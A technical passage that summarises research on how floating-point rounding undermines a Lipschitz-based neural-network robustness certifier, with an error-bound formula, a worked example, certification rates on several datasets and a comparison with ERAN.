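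Murray tested whether rounding errors affect the verified certifier. On the certifier's three original networks, a search found inputs that the certifier called robust but that the single-precision network classified differently after a change of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of ε, the search found no false certificates for ordinary test images. It did find some after Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger while keeping the accuracy nearly the same. On the altered MNIST network, at least 24 of the 9,549 certified images had a counterexample, and on the altered CIFAR-10 network at least 370 (7.9%) did.

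A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to different values, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and adds two limits on the rounding error. One, E₀, covers the original input, and the other, E₁, covers every input within distance ε. If m̂₀ is the difference in scores that the deployed network computes, the certified bound is

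m̂₀ − E₀ − Lε − E₁

The argument compares the deployed network with the ideal one at the original input, uses L to limit how much the ideal network can change between the original and changed inputs, and then compares the two networks again at the changed input. For example, with m̂₀ = 0.5, L = 1, ε = 0.3, E₀ = 0.02 and E₁ = 0.03, the bound is 0.5 − 0.02 − (1 × 0.3) − 0.03 = 0.15. The certifier computes the error limits layer by layer, from input to output. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a known factor and adds a limited amount of new error. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large to store.

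These limits assume the worst case in every layer. To tighten them, Murray also runs the network in double precision and measures how far the single-precision values differ from the double-precision ones. The table shows the share of test inputs certified. HIGGS is a physics dataset, and EMNIST consists of handwritten characters.

| Network | Ideal network | Deployed, worst-case limits | Deployed, with measurements |
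|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, widest network | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are large relative to the allowed change. The rounding error bounds grow with the norm of the whole input vector, while Lε depends only on the allowed change. The input norm is about 207 times the allowed change for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST with 62 classes. The EMNIST network lost only 1.16 points with the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

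Murray computes the stretch factors in double precision and adds a proved limit on the error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours in exact fractions. The theorems have machine-checked proofs, but nobody has formally verified the certifier itself, which is a Python program.

Accounting for rounding may weaken bound propagation more than it weakens Murray's certifier. Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, a tool whose linear bounds can include the rounding errors of the deployed network. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00% for ERAN in single precision, even though its result accounted for only part of the rounding. The share for Murray's certifier fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. ERAN attaches an error to each product in its calculation, and these errors build up through the layers. In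 double precision, rounding did not lower either tool's share, and in 16-bit precision neither tool could certify any images.
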